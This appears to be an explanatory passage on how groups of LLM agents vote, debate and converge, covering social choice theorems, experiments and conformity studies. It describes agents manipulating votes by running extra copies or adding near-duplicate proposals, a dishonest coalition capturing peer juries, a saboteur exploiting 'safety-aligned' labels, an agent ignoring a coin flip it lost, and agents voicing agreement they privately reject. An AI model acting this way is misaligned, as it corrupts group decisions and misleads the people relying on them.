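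Manipulation doesn't always hurt the group. At the dock it replaced A with B, which most agents prefer to A. But it also made the ballots misleading. Anyone who checked them would find four votes for B and none for C, and might drop C from the list of options the next day.

### Ways round the theorems

Both theorems assume that agents may rank the options in any order, but in some decisions only certain rankings occur. Suppose A, B and C are early, midday and late loading times. An agent's preferences are single-peaked if it has a favourite time and likes other times less the further they are from it in either direction. All seven delivery agents have single-peaked preferences.

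The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces no cycles when preferences are single-peaked. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no ordering of the options makes the preferences of the three voters in the cycle single-peaked. This is because the middle option is never anyone's last choice when preferences are single-peaked, but in the cycle each of the three options is one voter's last choice.

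The group can then use the median rule, which lines up the agents' favourites and picks the one in the middle:

A, A, A, **B**, B, C, C

Lying doesn't help under this rule. An agent that favours C can shift the median only by naming an earlier time than B, which would move the result further from C. The same protection applies to numbers. The median of the loading times 18, 20, 21, 23, 25, 50 and 50 is 23, and it would still be 23 if the last two agents reported 1,000. Taking the median of seven numbers is the same as discarding the three highest and three lowest, so, like other filters, it also discards accurate reports from vans that really do need 50 minutes.

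The protection largely disappears when options differ in more than one way, such as loading time and the number of vans per slot. Taking the median of each separately still works if an agent's favourite time doesn't depend on the number of vans. But if it does, even slightly, the agent may get a better result by misreporting its preferences.

Another way round Arrow's theorem is to have members score or grade each option instead of only ranking them, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Arrow overlooked. If the delivery agents report their utilities and the highest total wins, A wins with 36, ahead of B with 35 and C with 32. A welfare function is a formula that turns all members' utilities into one score for the group, and the simplest one adds them up. Under this method, how A compares with B depends only on the scores for A and B, so it meets the independence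 condition.

Score voting doesn't prevent lying, and Gibbard's theorem also covers scores. If one agent reported 9 instead of 7 for B, B would win by 37 to 36. A cap on scores limits the damage, but agents can still give the maximum to the options they want to help and zero to the rest. If they all did so, the vote would become approval voting and lose the information about how strongly they felt.

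A lottery can remove any reason for agents to misreport their preferences. Under the random ballot rule, each agent names its favourite option, and the group draws one ballot at random and follows it. An agent that names a different option only moves a seventh of the probability from its favourite to something it likes less. Caiata and colleagues propose giving every member an equal share of the probability, and random ballot is one way to do this. At the dock, however, A would win 43 percent of the time, even though most agents rank it last, and B would win only 29 percent of the time.

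Agents also have to accept the draw. In *Trilemma* (2026), LLM agents representing different colleagues had to fill jobs, and two data scientists' agents wanted the same one. A coin flip or drawing lots came up in 11 of 80 runs, but an agent announced an actual flip in only two. In one, the losing agent kept its claim and the jobs stayed unfilled. In the other, run with Kimi K3, the loser had promised in advance to abide by the result and did. A coin flip that exists only in an agent's message is also hard to check, so it would be safer to have ordinary code make the draw and assign the jobs.

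### Votes from copies

All of these rules assume that each agent has one vote. This is reasonable for people, but a program can be copied in seconds. Suppose the owner of an agent that ranks the schedules C, B, A starts two extra copies of it. C, which had been tied for last, now wins a plurality vote with 4 first choices to A's 3 and B's 2.

Some rules are harder to manipulate by adding copies of an agent than others. The table shows how many extra copies of that agent would make C the outright winner at the dock under each rule.

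| Rule | Winner without copies | Copies needed for C to win |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | B or C, depending on the tie-break | 1 |
| Plurality | A | 2 |
| Borda | B | 4 |
| Pairwise majority | B | 4 |
| Median | B | 4 |

Someone who can run two copies can run four without much difficulty. The random ballot rule protects well against lying, but it is also vulnerable to copying. Two extra copies would raise C's chance of winning from 2 in 7 to 4 in 9.

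An agent can also manipulate the vote by adding near-copies of an option. Suppose an agent proposes two more schedules that are almost the same as C but slightly worse, and every agent ranks them just below C. Under a Borda count with five options, C beats B by 20 points to 19, without any extra voters. This matters for LLM agents because they often write the proposals they vote on.

A rule is false-name-proof if no agent can gain by voting under extra identities. In a vote between A and B, a second vote for A must not raise A's chances, or a single supporter could gain by casting both. It must not lower them either, or an honest second supporter would do better not to vote. So once A has one vote, further votes for A can't matter, and the same is true of B. If all the votes are for A, then A can win. If both options have some support, the rule has to use the same fixed odds, such as a coin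 toss, whether the vote is 99 to 1 or 50 to 50.

Few groups would accept that, so the practical remedy is to control who gets a vote. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If each verified principal has one vote, however many agents it runs, the two extra copies of the C agent add no votes and the count goes back to 3, 2 and 2. This approach would suit the groups described in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), because their agents represent separate people or organisations whose goals may conflict. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal architecture that would link an agent to a legal person and attribute the agent's conduct to that person. A register of these links would also show which agents share an owner, though the proposal isn't about voting.

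Verification also has drawbacks. Somebody has to run the register, and principals have to give up their anonymity. An owner could still get several votes by setting up several companies. A haulier with forty vans might object to having the same vote as a haulier with one, but if votes depended on fleet size, someone would have to count the vans. A verified principal's agent might also vote against the principal's wishes if it is what *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* calls "faulty", meaning incompetent, misconfigured, compromised or malicious.

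### What LLM agent systems use

Early designers of LLM agent systems paid little attention to these questions. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) surveyed 52 systems and found that the most common arrangement was to let a single agent with a title such as "judge", "leader" or "planner" make the final decision. Nearly all the rest either used plurality voting, including versions that required a majority or unanimity, or had no clear method for collective decisions. One system maximised an externally defined utility. None of the systems that voted used a ranking method such as Borda.

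Zhao and colleagues then built GEDI, a module that could apply different voting rules to the same ballots. Ten agents running on the same model independently ranked the answers to multiple-choice questions, and the group was counted as correct if its top option was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, with four options per question. "One ballot" means following a randomly chosen agent's ranking, and "scores" means adding up numerical ratings.

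| Model | One ballot | Scores | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.6 | 80.7 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.8 | 63.0 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.3 | 74.9 | 73.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.0 | 37.7 | 45.9 | 46.3 |

For most models, the choice between ranking-based rules made little difference. Across eight models and three tests, the best and worst of six such rules, including plurality, were never more than 2.3 percentage points apart. This is probably because the rules only disagree when ballots are split in particular ways, and copies of one model tend to give similar ballots. Voting by numerical score was less dependable. On a separate set of science questions, it cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 66.2 percent with one ballot to 44.4 percent, which suggests that the small model was bad at turning its judgments into numbers.

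Most rules needed only three agents to improve on a single ballot. When Zhao and colleagues replaced some of the ten agents with random voters, most rules held up until there were about four of them, and plurality did better than expected. Plurality was weaker at ranking wrong answers at the bottom, and Borda was among the best at this. A group that mainly wants to avoid a terrible option might therefore prefer Borda, even if plurality finds the best option just as often.

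A single decision-maker that read the ballots was more fragile. With genuine ballots from the other agents, it usually did no better than a simple count of the votes. Some of these models also copied the ballots they saw when those ballots were random. With random ballots instead of genuine ones, Qwen2-72B's accuracy on the science questions fell from 86.0 to 36.7 percent, and GPT-4's fell from 92.8 to 87.3 percent.

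These are old models, and the tests can't show which rule is best for a loading schedule. The questions had correct answers and the agents had nothing to gain from any particular answer winning, so they had no reason to vote strategically. Random voters are also much less dangerous than a coalition that votes together.

The RoundTable experiments are more informative about conflicts of interest, because each agent wanted a larger share of the goods. Over the first three rounds, groups that ranked proposals averaged 77 percent of the possible benefit, compared with 64 percent for plurality and 22 percent for unanimity. Rankings helped early because they gave the group a winner even when each agent's first choice was its own proposal. By the tenth round, every rule except unanimity had reached 77 to 80 percent, and most of the differences among those rules were within the margin of error.

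Outcomes were less even under plurality, where the worst-off agent ended with 58 percent of what the best-off agent got, compared with 65 percent under ranking and 64 percent under majority rule. These gaps are suggestive at best, since each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. Extra rounds also had drawbacks, as messages grew 84 percent longer over time and ended up about 90 percent similar to those of the previous round. Ending the discussion when the language showed that it had stalled halved the number of rounds and improved the results.

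Some newer designs put more effort into deciding whose votes count. For instance, they may give more weight to agents with good track records. This makes new copies less useful, because a copy starts without a record. A patient attacker could still build up records for many agents before using them.

*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) describes robots that vote on who may join their group and who has to leave. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a body whose rules run as programs on a shared ledger, so no central authority has to enforce them. Each robot uses its own method to decide which members look suspicious and keeps that method hidden from the others. A dishonest robot therefore can't avoid suspicion by reading a public threshold and staying just below it.

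Robots in this system also earn tokens when their estimates are close to the swarm's collective estimate, and outliers earn nothing. This discourages false reports, but it also denies tokens to a robot that is right when most of the others are wrong. Voting on membership does not remove the need for an honest majority. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), Google DeepMind found in simulations with 100 agents that a dishonest coalition of about half the members could take over peer juries and use them to remove honest agents.

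## Combining judgments by voting or discussion

The delivery agents could each answer alone whether the bridge is open to vans and then vote, or they could discuss the question first. In many tests, discussion added little to a plain vote, and in some it made the result worse.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for voting on facts goes back to a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that every member of a group has the same probability of being right, that this probability is higher than one half, and that members make mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, a majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

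If five agents are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The 10 in the first term is the number of ways to pick which three agents are right. A majority of the seven delivery agents would be right 71 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven 75 percent. The theorem also implies that larger groups do worse when each agent is right less than half the time. If each agent is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 32 percent of the time and a majority of eleven 25 percent.

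LLM agents often make the same mistakes, because they are copies of one model or because their models learned from similar text. Suppose half of all questions about bridges are straightforward, and each agent gets 90 percent of those right. The other half concern recent closures that most of the agents' maps don't show, and each agent gets only 30 percent of those right. Each agent is still right 60 percent of the time overall. But a majority of five is right on 99 percent of the straightforward questions and only 16 percent of the others, which averages 58 percent. Adding agents makes the average worse:

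| Agents | Majority right, independent errors (%) | Majority right, shared errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 68 | 58 |
| 11 | 75 | 54 |
| 101 | 98 | 50 |

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how many independent agents a group is equivalent to. If N agents' answers have a correlation of ρ, the effective group size is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). In the bridge example ρ is 0.375, so five agents are equivalent to 2 independent ones, eleven to 2.3, and no number of agents to more than 2.7. The formula comes from an upper limit on the majority's error rate, so it doesn't show that extra agents do harm in this example.

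### Reading a split vote

Even if errors are independent, larger groups look more divided. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, count a group as visibly split if each side has at least two members. If each of K members is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the probability of a visible split is

1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

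The two subtracted terms are the chance that at most one member is right and the chance that at most one is wrong. Five agents that are each right 60 percent of the time would split in 58 percent of votes, and eleven in 97 percent, even though the majority of eleven is more likely to be right.

When each adviser is right 60 percent of the time, six is the smallest group in which a split is more likely than a correct majority. At 70 percent accuracy, the smallest such group is fourteen. At 80 percent or above, a split is never more likely than a correct majority, but splits are still common. Twenty advisers that are each right 90 percent of the time split in about 61 percent of votes, even though their majority is almost never wrong.

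A split is therefore no reason for a user to conclude that the vote has failed, but a narrower margin is weaker evidence that the majority is right. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are p/q raised to the power of the margin, where p is the chance that each adviser is right and q is the chance that it is wrong. With fourteen advisers at 70 percent accuracy, the majority is right 94 percent of the time on average, but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. A vote of 2 to 0 would be equally strong evidence because its margin is also two.

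Unanimity is weaker evidence of a correct answer when agents share errors. Five independent agents at 60 percent accuracy would all be wrong 1 percent of the time, but the agents with outdated maps would all be wrong 8 percent of the time and would disagree in only 26 percent of votes. Unusually little disagreement can therefore be a sign of shared errors, although easy questions also reduce disagreement.

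### How multi-agent debate works

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe the usual procedure for multi-agent debate:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent receives the answers that other agents gave and answers again, at the same time as the rest.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. They vote on their latest answers.

Without the second and third steps, this is a plain majority vote, so comparing the two shows what the discussion adds. Choi and colleagues made this comparison with five agents on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense and judgments of chatbot replies. In some debates every agent saw every answer, in others each saw only a few, and in others a central agent combined the answers after each round. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

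| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Best debate variant | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

With Qwen, voting's entire lead over debate came from arithmetic, where the vote got 99 percent of problems right and the best debate variant got 76 percent. On the other six benchmarks, that variant averaged 73.4 percent and the vote 73.2 percent. With Llama, the vote stayed about two points ahead even without arithmetic.

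When every Qwen agent saw every answer, average accuracy fell from 73.8 percent with two rounds of discussion to 70.5 percent with five. Choi and colleagues also tried a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on two of the benchmarks, and no form of debate beat the vote. On school mathematics, the vote scored 94.3 percent and the debates scored between 80 and 94 percent.

### Why discussion may add nothing

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts. Suppose the bridge is closed, and an agent starts with a count of 3 for "closed" and 2 for "open". It answers "closed" with probability 3/5. After each round, it adds 1 to the matching count for each answer it has read.

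If five agents start with these counts and each reads all five answers, including its own, three of the answers will be right on average. The new counts then average 6 to 4, which is still 60 percent. Four right answers would give 7 to 3, and two would give 5 to 5, but these differences average out over many debates. Such a process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

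Debate can even make the final vote less accurate. All five agents have read the same answers and shifted in the same direction, so their errors are no longer independent. In this example, the vote is right 68.3 percent of the time before debate and 66.7 percent after one round.

The proof assumes that agents give every answer the same weight, however good the argument for it, and that an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it hears from. The second assumption is plausible for copies of one model but not for an expert among novices. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theoretical model predicts.

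Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debates towards correct answers. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority's answer with a probability of 30 percent. Both versions raised the average accuracy of a two-round Qwen debate from about 73 to 76 percent, still slightly below the plain vote. Locking in every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it raised the average as high as 84 percent, but this requires knowing the correct answers in advance.

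### Making discussion help

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that every answer has the same weight. Their agents give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10. Language models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers trained the agents to give scores that matched their accuracy and to use each other's scores. If answers with high scores are right more often than answers with low scores, belief in the right answer rises on average.

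They also made the starting answers more varied by sampling ten and keeping five that covered as many different answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79 to 91 percent. The selection doesn't change how agents update their beliefs once the debate begins.

With both changes, debate beat a majority vote by an average of 1.7 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 2.4 points with Llama-3.1-8B across six benchmarks. Not all of this gain came from the confidence scores. Agents with the same varied start that were trained to pick the best answer, but not trained in confidence, came within 0.9 points of the full method with Llama, though they were 2.0 points behind with Qwen.

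Liu and colleagues instead drop the assumption that agents only count answers, and add a term for private critique, an agent's own judgment of the arguments it has read. Belief in the right answer rises if the critique favours that answer more than the agent's previous belief did. To improve this judgment, they had a model solve a problem several times, showed it two of its solutions, usually with different answers, and rewarded it when its final answer was right.

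Groups of five agents worked on four sets of mathematics problems, with one round of debate. After ordinary training in mathematics, agents running on Qwen3-8B-Base lost 0.6 points by debating instead of voting. After debate training, they gained 4.9 points by debating, reaching 61.6 percent. The gain was smaller with weaker models, and it came almost entirely from competition problems. On MATH500, a broader set of 500 problems, the gain was only 0.2 points.

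Liu and colleagues also explain why long debates give disappointing results. Even with good critique, each round helps less than the one before, while the agents' answers become more alike and the final vote becomes somewhat less effective. In most of their tests, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then fell.

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that discussion mixes answers regardless of whether they are true. They showed agents explanations with the answer removed. For both models tested this way, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, a correct explanation moved the agents further towards the right answer than a wrong one of equal length. An older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, did no better with debate than with voting, as the martingale argument predicts.

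The same paper divides the effect of debate into three parts. Suppose a majority vote is right on 75 of 100 questions, an outvoted agent has the right answer on 10 (the "recoverable headroom"), and no agent has it on the other 15. If debate recovers 4 of the 10, finds 1 of the 15 and spoils 3 of the 75, the group gains 2 points. Debate can recover few answers when the headroom is small, and it can spoil many when the group already votes well.

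To increase the room for improvement, the researchers made slightly altered copies of a model and picked four that tended to get different questions right. These groups beat ordinary debating groups by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the model and how the four were picked. Ordinary debate with Qwen3-4B also beat a vote among 20 answers by 3.2 points, but 2.5 of those points came from one set of 60 questions about morality. The paper warns against concluding that debate is generally better than voting.

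Another approach is to hold a discussion only when it seems likely to help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) cites a rival theory in which debate can beat voting if at least one agent's first response points clearly to the truth. In the paper's system, a lead agent first answers alone. It then consults other agents, one at a time, only if the probabilities behind its answer show that it was unsure. Only the leader revises its answer, so the assumption that each agent's belief matches the average of those it hears does not always hold.

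This system scored 87.2 percent on MATH-500 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 86.4 percent for a vote among seven answers and 74.8 percent for a debate among three agents. It used about 1,100 tokens (word fragments) per question, while the vote used 5,200 and the debate 11,800. With GPT-4.1-mini, all three methods scored within half a percentage point of one another, so the reduction in computation is better established than the gain in accuracy.

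### Voting or consensus after a discussion

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways to end a discussion among three agents with different expert roles. In the three consensus protocols, the agents revised a shared answer until a majority, two thirds or all of them agreed. In the four voting protocols, they discussed the question for three rounds and then voted on the proposed answers by plurality, ranking, approval or dividing 25 points among them.

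The table shows scores with Llama 3 8B. The single agent reasoned step by step, and the voting average leaves out approval.

| Test | Single agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reasoning) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
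| MuSR (reasoning) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on the reasoning tests. The margin was 26.4 points on MuSR (long murder mysteries), 13.1 on SQuAD 2.0 (a reading test), and only 0.2 on StrategyQA (questions that take several steps to answer). Consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on the three knowledge tests, but on two of them the difference was no larger than the usual variation between runs.

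Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that voting helps with reasoning because it preserves several lines of thought, while consensus helps with facts because several agents have to check the same statement. The SQuAD results partly fit this explanation. Voting did better when the text contained an answer, but consensus was better at recognising questions that the text couldn't answer.

Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59 percent of cases because the agents often approved every answer, which led to ties. A voting rule that works for people with firm opinions may therefore fail with agents that approve every option.

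The better protocol may also depend on the model. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three agents 264 questions about whether a statement follows from articles of Japanese law. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Best without discussion" is the highest score from several ways of prompting a single model, including a vote among three of its answers.

| Model | Best without discussion | Consensus | Voting after discussion |
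|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.5 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |

Voting worked better than consensus with the two 8-billion-parameter models, while consensus worked better with the two larger ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that stronger agents find real errors in one another's arguments, while weaker ones agree too soon. Four models are a small basis for a general rule, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so size may not explain the difference. The weakest and strongest models both did best without discussion.

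### Independent first drafts

The order of work also matters. In Kaesberg and colleagues' standard set-up, the first agent wrote an answer and the others often just polished it. When every agent had to draft its own answer before reading the others', accuracy on StrategyQA rose by an average of 3.3 points.

A stricter version raised it by 7.4 points. Each agent wrote a draft alone and in later rounds saw only the solutions from the previous round. This method works only with voting, because the agents never build a shared answer.

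Variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. Telling agents to be critical made their answers about as varied as the stricter drafting method did, but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. Adding agents also helped slightly, while adding rounds before the vote tended to hurt. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen3-8B. A few extra model calls are usually better used for additional independent answers than for more discussion.

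### When to overturn a majority

Independent drafts don't help if the group then outvotes the agent with the right answer. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao et al., 2026) measured how often this happens in groups of three agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents answered alone, debated for two rounds and then voted. They split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the outvoted agent was right in 175 of those splits. Overturning the majority in only those 175 cases would have raised accuracy from 74.3 to 84.3 percent.

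Such a rule has to be selective, because a wrong reversal lowers accuracy as much as a correct one raises it. Always siding with the minority would have lowered accuracy by 19 points. Asking another model, GPT-4o, to read the debate and decide also lowered accuracy, since it made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that the judge shares with the debaters.

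Their own system, Minority Sentinel, relies mainly on how the agents behaved. It records 22 features of each debate, such as whether the minority held its position, whether it brought new arguments and how much support each side's reasoning received. A small statistical model, trained on past debates with known answers, then estimates the chance that the minority is right. The system overturns the vote only when that chance is above a threshold. It made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones, a gain of 1.7 points.

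This figure is probably somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same questions they reported results on. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features by rating the arguments, but the system still gained 1.4 points without those features.

The gain was largest in school mathematics, where all 11 reversals were correct and accuracy rose by 8 points. In mathematics, an outvoted agent can point to a specific arithmetic mistake. On common-sense questions, where several answers may be plausible, the system correctly reversed the majority in 3 of the 54 cases where the minority was right, and wrongly reversed it in 2 other cases.

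## How agents pull one another toward agreement

LLM agents that can see one another's answers tend to switch to the most common one. This can bring a whole group to agreement without a vote, even if the agents' instructions never mention agreement.

### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave groups of agents a choice between two meaningless options. The options had names such as k and z, because models strongly prefer a word like "yes" to "no". Half the agents started with each option. The simulation then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their choices, and asked it to choose an option. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while those on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5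 Turbo never did.

For nine of the ten models tested, one formula closely matched the probability that an agent would pick the first option:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the first option's share of the group minus the other option's share. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the group is evenly split. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority.

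Suppose a delivery agent sees that four of the other six agents have picked channel 3 and two have picked channel 17. Channel 3's lead is 4/6 − 2/6, or 1/3. With β = 0, the agent picks at random. Its probability of picking channel 3 rises to 66 percent with β = 1 and 88 percent with β = 3.

A majority lasts only if β is above 1. If every agent chose again after seeing a lead of m, the new lead would average tanh(βm), which is close to βm when m is small. With β = 0.8, a lead of 0.10 shrinks to 0.08 and continues toward zero. With β = 1.5, the same lead grows to 0.15 and keeps growing until it reaches about 0.86, where tanh(1.5m) equals m and 93 percent of the agents are on one side.

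Full agreement requires a stronger force β. In a nearly unanimous group, each agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number is below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. When β is below this threshold, the group reaches full agreement only by a rare chance, and the expected time to reach it grows exponentially with the number of agents.

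In most models β also falls as the group grows, so each model has a critical size above which full agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

*Science Advances* published a version of the study in 2026. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares these sizes with the 150 to 200 relationships a person can keep up without rigid rules. However, Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the agents only saw lists of simple choices and didn't have to divide up work or resist a majority that was wrong.

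### Counting a long list

The size limit may have more to do with reading than with social influence. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the test with six models. All six easily followed a clear majority of 75 to 25 percent in groups of any size, but some became worse at following narrow majorities as the list of opinions grew. When Itkin added the total for each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, its majority force stopped falling with group size. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 counted perfectly without this help and showed no size limit.

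De Marzo and colleagues had considered this explanation and found that lengthening the list made no major difference in simple counting tasks. Similarly, in one of Itkin's own checks, GPT-4o did not get worse in larger groups when the prompt asked only which opinion was more common. It can apparently count a long list when that is the task, but does so less reliably when asked which opinion it supports. Supplying the totals would help in either case, and ordinary code can compute them.

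The two sets of limits are not directly comparable because Itkin places the limit where β falls to 1 and no majority can last, while De Marzo and colleagues use the higher threshold for full agreement. This may partly explain why Itkin's limit for GPT-4o is about 900 agents instead of 80. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9 at every group size, so Itkin counts it as having no limit. By the stricter standard, DeepSeek groups of more than about 45 agents would struggle to reach full agreement.

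### Following a majority that is wrong

An agent loses nothing by following the majority to channel 3, but the majority may be wrong about a fact, such as whether a bridge is open. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on nine sets of multiple-choice questions, from comparing line lengths to logic puzzles. Each agent saw the answers of seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. On average, the agents gave up their own answer for the wrong one in 13.3 percent of trials, compared with about 32 percent for people in the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic experiments with line lengths. The paper cites earlier work, including the 2025 benchmark BenchForm, as evidence that larger models conform less.

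The agents' conformity also depended on who their peers were. In some trials the prompt assigned the agent to a group, such as Group Blue, and labelled each peer as belonging to the same group or a different one. Other trials used real differences, between AI and humans or between model families. On average, conformity rose to 16.7 percent when the peers belonged to the agent's own group and fell to 7.6 percent when they didn't. It fell furthest, to 4.2 percent, when meaningless colour labels placed the peers in a different group. Since only the labels had changed, better checking can't explain this resistance.

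In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity to about 5.5 percent. An ally reduced conformity much less reliably among the LLM agents. The table shows the percentage of trials in which an agent adopted the wrong answer.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the agent's group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the agent's group | 16.7 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
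| From the other group | 7.6 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

Agents were more likely to side with their own group's mistake when an outsider gave the correct answer. They also conformed more often when their peers were labeled safety-aligned (19.6 percent) than when they were labeled not safety-aligned (6.2 percent). A saboteur could therefore gain influence simply by being labeled safety-aligned, unless somebody checks the labels.

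All these figures come from agents that answered immediately. When agents were prompted to reason step by step first, conformity without group labels halved to 6.7 percent and most differences between groups disappeared.

### Public agreement and private dissent

An agent's public statements can also differ from the view it gives in private. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested this with eight models and 100 scenarios, such as a meeting about a mandatory return-to-office policy. In each group of 20 agents, the prompts gave 16 reasons to oppose the policy and four reasons to support it. The agents stated these views when asked in private, but in the group discussion, between 64 percent (GPT-4o-mini) and 94 percent (Kimi-K2.7) of the opponents made neutral or supportive statements.

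Part of this conformity came from the prompts, which told opponents of the policy that the others seemed to support it and instructed them to try to fit in. Without those instructions, conformity fell from 92 to 52 percent with Llama 3.3 70B but only from 94 to 92 percent with Kimi-K2.7. The scoring relied on keywords and counted neutral remarks as conformity, so the rates don't measure open support. They may still be too low, since human raters who checked 100 of the GPT-4o-mini scenarios found more conformity than the keyword scoring did.

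Psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when most members of a group reject a position but each believes that the others accept it. After the discussion, agents running on Kimi-K2.7 estimated that 42 percent of their group opposed the policy, but 80 percent actually did. GPT-4o agents estimated 49 percent.

YS then added a message from a dissenter and counted the scenarios in which open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points. With seven of the eight models, a dissenter who only voiced concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them had this effect in at most 26 percent of scenarios. Four of the models also received stronger messages:

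| Dissenter's message | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi-K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voices concerns | 14 | 48 | 9 | 0 |
| Mentions several others who privately agree | 10 | 64 | 47 | 0 |
| Reports an anonymous poll with 80 percent opposed | 8 | 25 | 36 | 0 |

Surprisingly, the poll was less effective than the vague remark about others who agreed, even though it gave the true level of opposition.

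If the three agents at the loading dock that favour schedule A spoke first, the four that rank it last might each hide their dissent and call it reasonable. A would then appear to have everyone's support, although it would lose to B in a secret vote between the two.

### How a slight preference becomes a group's position

A model often leans towards one option even before an agent hears from anyone else. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, add this lean to the majority-force formula as a bias, h:

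P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

A positive h favours the first option. Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. An agent that sees an even split then picks the first option with a probability of 69 percent, and a large group that starts evenly split ends up mostly on that side. But if at least 72 percent of the agents start with the second option, conformity outweighs the bias, and the group settles with about 94 percent of its members on the second option. At this β, an h above about 0.27 prevents this, and the group always ends up mostly on the first option, however it starts.

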